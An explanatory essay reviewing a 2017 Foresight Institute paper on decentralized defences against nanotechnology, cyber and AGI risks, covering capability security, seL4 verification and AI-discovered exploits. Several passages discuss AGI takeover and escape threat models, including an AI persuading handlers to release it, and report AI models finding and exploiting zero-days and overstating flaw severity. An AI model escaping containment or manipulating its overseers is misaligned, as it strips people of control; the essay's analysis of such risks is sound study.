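# Foresight Institute's 2017 paper on decentralized, security-first approaches to cyber, nanotechnology and AGI risks

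## What did the paper propose, and how would it guard against nanotechnology?

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), a 34-page paper by Christine Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann, is about how to survive two technologies that did not yet exist: manufacturing with atomic precision, and artificial intelligence that outdoes people at every intellectual task. The three distrust any plan that puts one institution or machine in charge of safety. They want power spread among many parties who watch each other, and they believe this cannot work on computers that an attacker can take over.

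Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area that studies powerful emerging technologies. Miller, a computer scientist then at Google, works on secure programming. Duettmann had written a master's thesis at the London School of Economics on ethical standards for AI. Much of their material on nanotechnology goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described nanoscale machines and defences against them.

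The paper followed the First Colloquium on Catastrophic and Existential Risk, which the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences at UCLA held from 27 to 29 March 2017. The Garrick Institute's *Attendees to the First Colloquium On Catastrophic And Existential Risk* lists some 40 participants, among them philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers. Their main goal, according to UCLA Samueli's *Q&A* (2017), was to start quantifying the risks for policy makers. Peterson, one of the featured speakers, told the interviewer, "Without numbers, you can't make decisions." The paper has few such numbers and gives no probability for any of its catastrophes, though its authors recommend an early quantitative risk assessment for advanced nanotechnology.

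It is unclear whether the paper appeared in the colloquium's printed proceedings. Google Research's catalogue, which lists it under Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2017), gives the colloquium as the venue, and Foresight's later typeset edition of *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) names the colloquium on its title page. A proceedings volume exists, since Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, place their own contribution on its pages 41 to 62, but the Foresight edition cites no proceedings pages. The announcement of the volume by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge named only a selection of four papers, none of them Foresight's. The authors credit the colloquium only with stimulating the project.

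The paper's stated aim is to introduce "a variety of possible options" and broaden the discussion, not to present one coherent strategy. By that standard, an option can be worth listing even if it has a gap. The nanotechnology proposal has a large one, which the authors acknowledge.

### The terms, and why the nearer risks come first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means a machine that equals a human, but Peterson and colleagues use the term for AI that exceeds human ability in all intellectual tasks, since many people expect machines that reach the human level to pass it soon afterwards. A singleton, in Bostrom's usage, is a world order with one decision-making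 agency at the top, which may be an AI, a government or a binding set of rules. In a multipolar world, several AIs, states or organisations hold power and none can dominate the rest.

The paper defines nanotechnology as precise control of the structure of matter and uses a four-level scale from Drexler and Dennis Pamlin. Level 1 includes chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, nanolithography and biotechnology. At Level 2, large molecules assemble themselves into atomically precise structures, or instruments put them in place mechanically. Level 3 consists of productive nanosystems, which are molecular machinery that makes things, whether it imitates biology or looks more like a factory. Level 4 is high-throughput manufacturing with atomic precision. The authors think Level 4 is decades away and that the serious danger lies there.

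They worry less about accidents at Level 4 than about deliberate abuse, as Bostrom did in 2002. Engineers can guard against accidents by avoiding self-replication, making tiny robots depend on a chemical not found in nature, or designing them so that almost any mutation would disable them. The later paper omits Bostrom's caveat that military competition may push people to use the technology in ways that bring back the risk of accidents, as nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert did.

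The paper is organised around the argument that a world safe against one class of attacks is also safe against any subset of them. Biotechnology uses molecular machines similar to those that nature happened to discover, so in theory it is a subset of nanotechnology, and advanced nanotechnology could carry out any biological attack. A world safe against a Level 4 attack would therefore already be safe against a biological one. The paper likewise argues that today's cyber attacks are a small subset of what AGIs will be able to do, so a world safe against AGI would already be safe against cyber attack.

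This means working on biology and computers first. The problems there are already real, progress on them is valuable in itself, and the institutions people build to address them may carry over to later problems. Peterson and colleagues want the software of the American electric grid rebuilt before anything else on their list.

The inference is sound, but only in one direction. Defeating every pathogen would still leave the world open to attacks that only Level 4 machinery can make, so the early work is necessary but may be far from sufficient. The inference also depends on how the world is made safe. If a few governments kept all Level 4 factories under guard, they might prevent nanotechnology attacks while a small laboratory could still grow a virus. The authors answer that preventing hostile nanotechnology would require watching small groups that use ordinary, general-purpose synthesis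 equipment, which would also catch those making pathogens. That is plausible, but it rests on a guess about what a Level 4 workshop will look like.

Biotechnology also fits awkwardly into the scale. The paper says people have not seen Levels 1 to 3 as carrying catastrophic risk, yet it places biotechnology in Level 1 and treats a biological attack as a grave danger throughout. Bostrom had listed a genetically engineered agent among the ways humanity could go extinct, and cited a modified mousepox virus that Australian researchers made by accident, which had a mortality of 100 per cent. It seems better to read the scale as a measure of manufacturing ability, not danger.

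### Who does the watching?

A biological attack, unlike a cyber attack, has an observable physical component. That suggests nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, where treaties backed by monitoring have helped keep the weapons out of use since 1945. But nuclear programmes are large enough to detect by satellite, whereas a biological or nanotechnology weapons laboratory could be a few people in a small room, and inspectors would have to verify their work at the level of molecules. Peterson and colleagues concede that prevention would take about as much monitoring as there is in a pervasive surveillance state.

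The paper considers sophisticated attackers, including states that stockpile weapons for war, as well as people of modest skill who copy methods that experts have worked out, as happened with the elite malware Stuxnet. It doubts that existing surveillance is enough to stop them. The illegal drug trade moves enormous sums in secret despite decades of policing, and a weapons laboratory could use the same channels. The paper raises the possibility of legalising drugs to shrink that hidden financial system, but calls the idea controversial.

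If close monitoring is unavoidable, its design matters a great deal, and the authors distinguish three styles:

- Top-down surveillance, in which an authority watches everyone else. They expect it to lead to abuse.
- Mutual transparency, which the writer David Brin advocated in *The Transparent Society* (1998). Citizens watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. This could hold abuse in check, but it would destroy privacy.
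- A decentralized network of automatic watchers, which keep what they observe confined and reveal it to a human only when it meets clear criteria that everyone agreed in advance. The authors prefer this, and admit that it would be difficult to build.

Peterson and colleagues' example of automated monitoring is ThinThread, a system William Binney started while he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It filtered the data it collected and encrypted individuals' records, which analysts could read only after a judge had found probable cause to connect the person with serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the 11 September 2001 attacks and later adopted a similar system without the filtering and encryption. This history comes from an interview with Binney, so it is largely his own account.

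ThinThread only partly fits the paper's preferred approach. It hid data until a condition was met, but a single agency ran it, and a judge rather than an agreed automatic test unlocked the data. Its privacy protections lasted only as long as that agency chose to keep them. That is a decent argument for a network that no single organisation can switch off, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build one.

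### From design-ahead to the active shield

Engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can make it, because they understand the physics but lack the tools. The defence against nanotechnology would begin by using this gap, an approach Drexler called "design-ahead". People could design a defence and test it in simulation years before anybody could manufacture it or the weapons it is meant to stop.

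Peterson and colleagues argue that the system should be designed in the open, so that every party can inspect it and check that nobody has hidden a weapon or back door inside. The designers would also publicly commit to a simultaneous multilateral release, in which all parties deploy the system at the same time once deployment becomes possible. Peterson and colleagues favour this approach because it would require the least trust in any one institution's honesty.

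The parties would then deploy an active shield, Drexler's term for a standing defence that detects and stops attacks made with advanced nanotechnology. The authors consider this much more achievable than preventing anyone from launching an attack. They describe a network of systems that monitor the world and each other. If one malfunctions, the others take immediate physical action against it before the problem spreads. The shield would enforce "rules of voluntarism", which roughly means that nobody may use force on anyone else. The authors call the goal mutually assured survival, in contrast to the mutually assured destruction of the nuclear age. The whole proposal depends on having computers that no enemy can hijack.

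The authors write that the design-ahead window "seems unlikely to be successfully exploited in a safety effort." Each side can learn from detailed designs what its rival will soon be able to build, and one side may be ready to deploy first. Even if nobody wants a war, each side has reason to fear an attack and therefore reason to strike first. This is called first-strike instability, or, as the authors also call it, following the psychologist Steven Pinker, a Hobbesian trap.

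They give no model, but a small one shows how little fear it takes. Say a government values peace at W, striking first at F, and being struck at L, with W the best and L the worst. If it thinks the other side will strike with probability p, waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pL. Striking first is worth more whenever

p > (W − F) / (W − L).

With W at 100, F at 90 and L at 0, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough to justify striking first. Nuclear weapons on submarines keep this threshold high because a country that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return, which puts F close to L. A nanotechnology attack that disarmed the victim completely would raise F towards W and lower the threshold towards zero. Each government also knows that its rival is making the same calculation, which raises p on both sides.

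The shield makes this worse in one respect. A single state could use a system that can take physical action anywhere, against anyone who breaks its rules, for conquest. A government that deployed the shield a month early would have carried out the first strike that the shield was supposed to rule out. Peterson and colleagues write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge."

Bostrom had described much of the difficulty fifteen years earlier. A destructive nanobot seemed considerably easier to develop than a global shield against it, so he expected a period of vulnerability after the weapon existed but before the shield did. Regulating the technology during that period would be hard because it needs no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous manufacturing plants. He also warned that foresight may not help much, because people predicted the US-Soviet nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.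 That is a serious objection to relying on design-ahead, which applies foresight to engineering.

Openness has its own risk, since publishing the design of a shield is safe only if it helps defenders more than attackers. Foresight had debated the risks of openness long before 2017. In Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology*, a post on whether decentralized control is feasible, Peterson discussed four policy scenarios by the futurist Jamais Cascio, who called one of them "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse". If many people understand molecular manufacturing, more of them can recognise an attack and respond to it, but one angry person might also unleash destruction from anywhere. Cascio leaned towards the hopeful version, though he granted that humanity would not last long if everyone knew how to make a device that destroys the planet at the push of a button. He thought a world with both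 widespread access and general caution was the least likely of the four. Peterson replied that we should keep examining decentralized options to see whether they could be made to work, which is a reasonable research programme but doesn't resolve Cascio's worry.

### Is the shield itself a singleton?

The authors write that the shield, once deployed, would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force". This is odd in a paper that argues against centralized solutions, because a monopoly of force is the usual definition of a state, and this one would cover the world.

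The proposed shield has no single ruler. Many parties own the watchers, the other watchers can overrule any one of them, and the rules forbid coercion without telling people how to live. But Bostrom deliberately defines a singleton broadly, to include any binding set of rules that can enforce itself and suppress every challenge to its own authority, however many parties do the enforcing. The shield appears to fit that definition, though it is a limited singleton with only one job.

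How reassuring the thinness is depends on who can change the rules, which the paper does not specify. Somebody has to decide what counts as force and where the tripwires lie, and will want to revise those decisions when a new kind of weapon appears. Any body that can revise them is the agency at the top. Without one, humanity has to live under the rules its engineers wrote before deployment, including their mistakes. The paper opens with James Madison's remark that a government must first control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. Mutual watching is the paper's answer to the problem of making a government control itself. It would protect people from a corrupt watcher, but not from a bad rule that all the watchers enforce.

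Two years later, Bostrom drew conclusions from similar dangers that openly favored centralization. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which was not a reply to Foresight, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn one that destroys the civilisation that finds it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually produce one, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everybody condemns, that no dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, and that human motives vary enough for somebody to want the worst. His cases include a weapon that small groups can make easily and a technology that rewards powerful states for striking first. Peterson and her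 co-authors could not solve the second problem.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He does not assert that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that these powers could serve a tyranny. To show what extreme policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings, and an officer reviews them only when something seems suspicious.

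Bostrom's version is technically close to the automated monitoring that Foresight prefers, in which machines process everything and people see only what triggers an alarm. The two disagree over who should own the network and respond to the alarms. Against a lone attacker, Bostrom's version has the advantage that a specific authority must respond. Foresight's version prevents any authority from quietly turning the system on its critics, as long as the monitors stay independent of each other. Central control doesn't solve the first-strike problem between rival states, because governments would still have to agree on the central authority before one of them felt strong enough to become it.

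## Can computers be made secure before AGI arrives?

The active shield and the network of watchers both need computers that no enemy can hijack. Peterson and colleagues say any plan for AGI needs them too. Even if the builders of the first AGI contain it perfectly, they argue, knowledge of how to build one will spread and somebody will release another. After that, the only limits on an AGI are the rules that other systems enforce, and an AGI that can break into those systems can ignore the rules.

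"Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks: Decentralized Approaches to Reducing Risks" argues that making computers secure doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. According to the paper, computer scientists have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but hardly anybody uses them.

### One file instead of the whole disk

The main technique is capability-based security. Suppose Ana's text editor has a plug-in that sorts the lines of a file alphabetically. On an ordinary computer, the editor calls `sort("names.txt")`. The plug-in receives only the file's name, so it has to open the file through the operating system, which checks that Ana has permission. The plug-in runs with all of Ana's permissions, so it can also read her tax returns, delete her photographs and send data over the internet. If its author is malicious, or an attacker finds a flaw in it, she could lose all her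 files.

On a capability system, the editor opens the file itself and calls `sort(file)`. Here `file` is an object capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The plug-in has no command for opening files by name and no reference to the network. It can still ruin the list, because sorting a file means rewriting it, but it can't access the tax returns. This follows the principle of least authority, which gives each component only the access its task requires. The paper lists this principle among six ways to align an agent's decisions with the wishes of whoever gave it the job.

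The scheme fails if the plug-in can get extra references by other means. Under the rules in Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), an object can get a reference in only four ways. It may hold one when the system starts. It may create something new, such as a temporary file, and so hold the first reference to it. Its creator may give it references that the creator already has. Or an object that can reach two others may give one a reference to the other, as the editor does when it hands the file to the plug-in. If nothing that can reach both the plug-in and the network gives the plug-in a reference to the network, the plug-in will never reach it. An engineer can therefore limit the damage without reading the plug-in's code.

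Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that capabilities also prevent an attack known as the confused deputy. Mainstream operating systems keep lists of who may access what, so an attacker can trick a privileged program into misusing its own permissions. If Ana isn't allowed to access the company's billing records but a shared sorting service is, she can give the service the name of the billing file and have it scramble the records. With capabilities, she would have to give the service a reference to the file, which she doesn't have.

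### What does the seL4 proof cover?

None of this helps if the operating system that enforces the capabilities is itself insecure. The paper's best example of one that seems secure is seL4, a microkernel. Only the bare minimum of a microkernel system runs with full control of the hardware, while drivers, file systems and everything else run as ordinary programs. Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney, puts seL4 at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

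seL4's small size made formal verification possible, meaning a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification. The central proof shows that seL4's C code does what the specification says and nothing more. Another proof connects the C code to the binary that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that, under this specification, a program running on seL4 cannot change another program's data, read its secrets or block its access to resources without authorisation. The full set of proofs exists for only some types of processor.

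The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since its team completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code around it, such as the code that starts the machine.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. This includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of boot code. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. Devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, must behave themselves. The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing channels, where an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

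### Does it matter how clever the attacker is?

Peterson and colleagues claim that, so far as a system is formally secure, its security "is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". This is the paper's most important technical claim, since it's the reason to think that security work done before AGI will still hold afterwards. The logic is good, because a proof that no program can overwrite another's data without permission covers every possible program, including those only a superintelligence would think of.

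But the claim holds only for the property in the theorem, and only while the assumptions are true. A cleverer attacker will be better at finding flaws the proof doesn't cover. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had proved correct. Testing it with Claude's help found two bugs after 105 million executions, both outside the code that the proof covered.

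Even the proof checker can have flaws. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of the widely used proof system Lean, reports that AI agents found flaws in Lean's core checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so users can test a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. The seL4 proofs use a different system, Isabelle/HOL, and the project considers its hardware assumptions much more likely to cause problems than a flaw in the checker.

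Hardware has caused many security problems since 2017. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in mainstream processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing how quickly data comes back. The seL4 proof does not cover such timing channels. Heiser adds that if someone can make the hardware misbehave, for instance with Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by accessing it repeatedly, "all bets are off".

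A proof that a computer is secure does not cover the people who operate it. Bostrom had warned that an AI on a secure, isolated computer might still talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson and colleagues could not rule this out, but wrote that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us", and suggested experiments to measure it. Francesco Salvi and colleagues later ran a related experiment, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated online against either a human or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

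This doesn't show that Bostrom was right, because shifting a stranger's view on a policy question is much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule. But it does make the authors' confidence look premature, particularly as an AI could try thousands of people and needs only one to give in. Capabilities don't protect against persuasion, because if a plug-in persuades Ana to hand over her passwords, the system will carry out her decision.

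### Why do the known techniques go unused?

The paper argues that economics keeps computers insecure. Software worth trillions of dollars already rests on foundations that nobody can secure, and few customers will pay to rebuild it from scratch. New companies could start afresh, but they have little reason to. Attackers go after big targets, so a small firm only needs to be harder to attack than other firms, and the usual "best practices" are enough for that. By the time the firm becomes a big target, it has enough money to manage its insecurity without fixing it.

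A disaster might not change this. The paper predicts that a panicked industry would put even more effort into familiar methods that cannot work, because an emergency is a bad time to try something that looks experimental.

Peterson described a more drastic remedy to Wiblin (2017), in *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement*. Somebody she didn't name had proposed that the US government announce that in ten years it would publish every software flaw the National Security Agency had stockpiled. Everyone would then have a deadline for abandoning Windows, Apple's systems and the rest. It's a clever way to make the danger hard to ignore, but publishing the flaws would help criminals attack every hospital that hadn't switched in time, so companies might reasonably bet that the government would back down.

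The paper's remedy is genetic takeover, a term borrowed from biology for growing a new system inside the entrenched one until the old one is no longer needed. The new system has to be useful from the start, while the old one still dominates. Personal computers, for example, complemented mainframes before displacing them. Building codes work in a similar way when they require owners to reinforce against earthquakes as they renovate. For software, one could run Linux as a guest on top of seL4, keep the old applications and move the critical parts out of the guest one at a time.

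According to the paper, a security mechanism that costs even 3 per cent more than the insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread, which leaves this approach little room to succeed. The paper gives no source for the number, though it is easy to believe that added cost discourages adoption.

Secure hardware is far above that limit. Peterson and colleagues worry about trapdoors built into chips at the factory, and they think it likely that the NSA has already ordered Intel and AMD to install some. They infer this from the agency's demands on software companies and have no direct evidence. They propose an open-source processor design, with a proof of security, running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A program would randomize the processor's layout on each chip. A saboteur at the factory couldn't know which part of the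 chip would do what, so a trapdoor that worked on most chips would have to be big enough to see under an electron microscope.

Such a processor would take at least 10 times as long as an ordinary one to do the same work. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs by having many computers repeat and agree on the same work, would multiply that time by at least another 10,000. Together, they would turn a one-second job on an ordinary chip into one lasting at least 27 hours. If customers won't accept a 3 per cent loss of performance, neither can replace ordinary computers for general use.

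### The flaw-finders arrive

The paper expected attackers to eventually force people to deal with insecure computers. In 2017 intelligence agencies were collecting zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. The paper predicted software that would find new ones by itself while in contact with its target, and considered it likely to come before AGI. Peterson told Wiblin that in perhaps two or three years AI would be able to probe for flaws automatically, and that the result could be a catastrophe, though not an existential one.

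She was several years too early, but the paper had the order right. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

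Anthropic's researchers also asked Mythos to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test removed the browser's other defences, so these attacks would not necessarily work against a normal copy of Firefox. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) had reported that models with their cyber safeguards disabled had compromised a hardened simulated network without human help.

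Prices like these undermine the small firm's strategy of relying on attackers to prefer bigger targets. That strategy works when an attack takes months of expert labour, because the attacker has to choose a victim. If an attack takes only an overnight run, the attacker can target everyone, including small firms.

Fixing the flaws is much slower than finding them. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects as of 22 May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes, or about 6 per cent. Some of the backlog is less alarming than it sounds, since Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 published flaws with official identifiers.

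Peterson had told Wiblin that patching was hopeless, comparing the systems to a rusty pail that springs a new leak wherever you mend it. The figures seem to support her, but curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, is a good counterexample. Its lead developer wrote in daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. So patching can make a program nearly secure if the program is small and its developers maintain it obsessively. It is unclear whether anyone can do this for tens of millions of lines.

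The paper also predicted that entrenched systems would not survive attackers of this kind, but so far they have. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies and open-source developers before anyone else, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". The paper said little about this possibility. Owners can use the same program as attackers to find flaws first, which gives insecure systems more time and may also weaken the pressure to replace them.

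### Would blockchains breed something better?

Peterson and colleagues argued that Bitcoin and Ethereum were already under intense pressure to be secure, because they hold money that anyone can try to steal and nobody compensates the victims. They expected this pressure to make weak systems fail early and visibly, leaving only "bulletproof" ones, which might later replace conventional software.

The paper already had to explain away a theft from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In 2016 an attacker took about $60 million by requesting the same money repeatedly, which worked because the DAO's code paid out a withdrawal before recording it. The paper argues that the flaw was in the DAO's program and that Ethereum itself worked correctly. It makes the same distinction for Bitcoin, where thieves had robbed the exchanges but had not broken the protocol.

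The distinction also fits a much bigger theft. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported that November in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's November account of the company's investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. These methods target a company and its staff, and they are no reason to doubt the security of the underlying blockchains.

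Still, this distinction defends the protocols better than it supports the paper's hope that a hostile environment would breed secure projects. Ten years after the DAO theft, one of the biggest businesses in that environment lost about a hundred times as much. Cost is part of the explanation. If computing on Ethereum is 100,000 times as expensive as ordinary computing, an exchange will do most of its work on ordinary computers, with their usual weaknesses. Insecure projects were also weeded out less ruthlessly than the paper assumed. After the DAO theft, Ethereum's community rescued the victims by changing the software to create a version of the transaction history in which the money had never been taken. The paper calls this a "terrible precedent".

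### How far had the secure systems got by 2026?

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) lists several attempts at a genetic takeover and acknowledges that industry had not widely adopted any of them. Three have made progress since then.

The seL4 kernel has made the most progress. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, and Heiser reports that it also runs in national security systems. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to steal a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody succeeded. In June, the verification firm Proofcraft (2026) proved that a version for machines that mix safety-critical tasks with less important ones is correct on RISC-V processors. Heiser had not expected this proof until 2027. In August, Proofcraft completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors.

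But Heiser also calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes", because it comes without a file system, networking or drivers. Most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university. Newer systems built on seL4 should help, such as LionsOS, which can carry out a small-scale genetic takeover by running unmodified Linux drivers inside a sealed virtual machine.

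CHERI builds capabilities into the processor, so that hardware can stop a program from accessing memory it has no right to use. This protection targets memory-handling errors, which make up most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe. The UK government put £70 million into the programme behind CHERI from 2019, to correct what UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) calls a "critical market failure". CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds adoption growing, but mostly in evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. The CHERI Alliance lists a shortage of production chips and limited commercial demand among the obstacles.

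In November 2025, the British firm SCI Semiconductor was waiting for its first CHERI chips to come back from the factory and planned mass production for 2026, according to CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025). Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) reported that the firm raised £5 million in September to expand production, which is tiny compared with an installed base worth trillions.

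Miller's project, Secure EcmaScript, has become Hardened JavaScript, which lets a web program run other people's code with only the references it chooses to give that code. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, has used it since 2023 to confine plug-ins. It is therefore in use in cryptocurrency, the hostile ecosystem where the authors expected secure software to grow, but most websites don't use it.

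The biggest change since 2017 may be in how much work it takes to prove software correct. The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, and Heiser notes that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If specifications grow in step with code, an operating system of ten million lines would need about 15 million person-years. Splitting it into separate modules would reduce the work, but it would still have been too much for anyone to attempt.

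AI could make that calculation obsolete. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to prove key security properties of the main software library behind the messaging app Signal, down to its machine code. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust some 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, and a mistake in those lines could mean that a valid proof establishes the wrong property. Before agents could verify an entire operating system, someone would have to specify what it is supposed to do.

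## Would many AGIs be safer than one?

Secure computers would let AGIs enforce rules on each other, but people would still have to decide how many AGIs to build and whom they should serve. In 2017 much of the discussion followed Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both worried that a single AGI might dominate the world and concentrated on giving it the right goals. Peterson and colleagues wanted many AGIs with different owners, none strong enough to dominate the rest.

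### Civilization as a superintelligence

Their main argument goes like this:

1. Civilization can solve far more problems than any person can, so it is already a superintelligence, made up of both people and machines.
2. It has no utility function, meaning no single score that it tries to maximise. It consists of parties with different aims who make requests of each other.
3. Laws and customs that developed over thousands of years have made most of these dealings voluntary. People agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so civilization tends, imperfectly, towards Pareto-preferred changes, which make someone better off and no one worse off.
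4. If AGIs arrive gradually and work for many different parties, they will join this network. Civilization as a whole will still be more intelligent than any one of them, even when machines do most of its thinking.
5. No designed replacement would clearly serve people better, and the world is unlikely to adopt one anyway. People should therefore strengthen civilization and defend it.

Whether civilization counts as a superintelligence depends on how one measures intelligence. The paper uses a thought experiment that Miller and Drexler published in 1988, in which an experimenter puts something in a box, passes problems in through a window, and offers rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but can do little else. A person can solve many more problems, and an industrial civilization vastly more than that. By this measure civilization is obviously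 superintelligent. But that doesn't mean civilization thinks quickly or plans well, which might matter more in a conflict with an AGI.

The claim about voluntary exchange is weaker. A factory and its customers can both gain from a deal that poisons a river and harms people downstream who never agreed to it. Peterson and colleagues allow for this with the word "imperfectly", but an economy of AGIs could make such side effects much larger. People also need something to offer, and Peterson and colleagues treat the loss of this bargaining power as a separate problem.

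The bigger difficulty is that the authors' most developed argument assumes a slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually from human level to far beyond it. Yet they agree with Bostrom that a hard takeoff, in which the change is sudden, is more likely and more dangerous. The argument also assumes that the world has already adopted secure computing.

### What if one AGI gets there first?

Peterson and colleagues make a separate argument about what could be done in a hard takeoff. Bostrom's plan assumes that people can shape the first AGI's goals. In their view, anyone who can do that should also be able to stop the AGI from taking over. Those people could then spread the technology among many parties at once, so that its copies served different ends and kept each other in check.

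This is partly right. If developers can reliably give an AGI any goal, they can tell it never to seize power. That may be easier than describing everything people value, so developers with limited control might be able to build a restrained AGI but not a benevolent one. They would still need a reliable way to instil a goal, which is a large part of the problem Bostrom and Yudkowsky were working on.

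But restraining one AGI doesn't create a lasting balance among many. Suppose the developer gives copies to a hundred governments and companies, and each owner tells its copy to improve itself. If one owner starts two months before the others and capability doubles every year, the leader will be about 12 per cent ahead, and the others can probably restrain it together. If capability doubles every week, the leader will be about 400 times as capable as the others. A hard takeoff is much closer to the weekly case. Keeping the balance would require somebody to control how fast every copy improved, which would make that controller very similar to a singleton.

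The developer would also have to give away what might be the greatest advantage anyone has ever held. Peterson and colleagues explain how this would benefit humanity, but not why the developer would do it.

*WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of Foresight Institute's later book, extends the worry about first strikes to AGI, since a government might attack a rival that seemed about to gain control of the world. Zweibelson (2023), who works on strategy at US Space Command, similarly warns that a singleton, though it might end war, might also start one against those still trying to build their own. These risks are a good reason not to race for a singleton, but they don't fully justify the plan to share the technology, because a frightened government might not believe a rival's promise to share.

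### Avoiding the worst instead of seeking the best

Peterson and colleagues also object that the single-AGI plan depends on solving problems in moral philosophy, which they expect to remain unsolved when the technology arrives. In Bostrom's example, people tell an AGI to make paperclips, and it converts most of the solar system, including them, into paperclips. To prevent this, its designers must work out what people really want. Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. He called even a more modest plan, an AI that carries out limited tasks, "insanely difficult", and Peterson and colleagues agree.

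Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare the search for perfect goals for an AGI to the old political question of who should rule. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they think political philosophy advanced when people asked instead whether there had to be a single ruler.

The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky meant his proposal to spare programmers from settling ethics themselves by having the AI work out what people would want on reflection. A decentralized plan also raises moral questions. Somebody has to define force, as the active shield would also require, and decide who owns what at the start and whether an AI's own consent matters. People have courts and legislatures for some of these questions, and answering them doesn't require a complete theory of the good. So the decentralized plan does need less philosophy, though it still needs some.

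Peterson and colleagues use a constitution as their model for this. They mention the Swiss and British constitutions but concentrate on the American one, whose founders had to design an institution far more powerful than any individual and staff it with people they didn't trust. The founders' main aim was to prevent tyranny, so they divided power among branches with reasons to resist each other. The paper's term for this is "depessimizing", which means avoiding the worst outcomes instead of looking for the best one. Peterson and colleagues gladly accept that checks and balances make a government slower.

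The paper calls it extraordinary that the US Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years. It also acknowledges that AGI is a harder problem, because the founders could draw on a long history of human politics and nobody has similar experience with AGIs.

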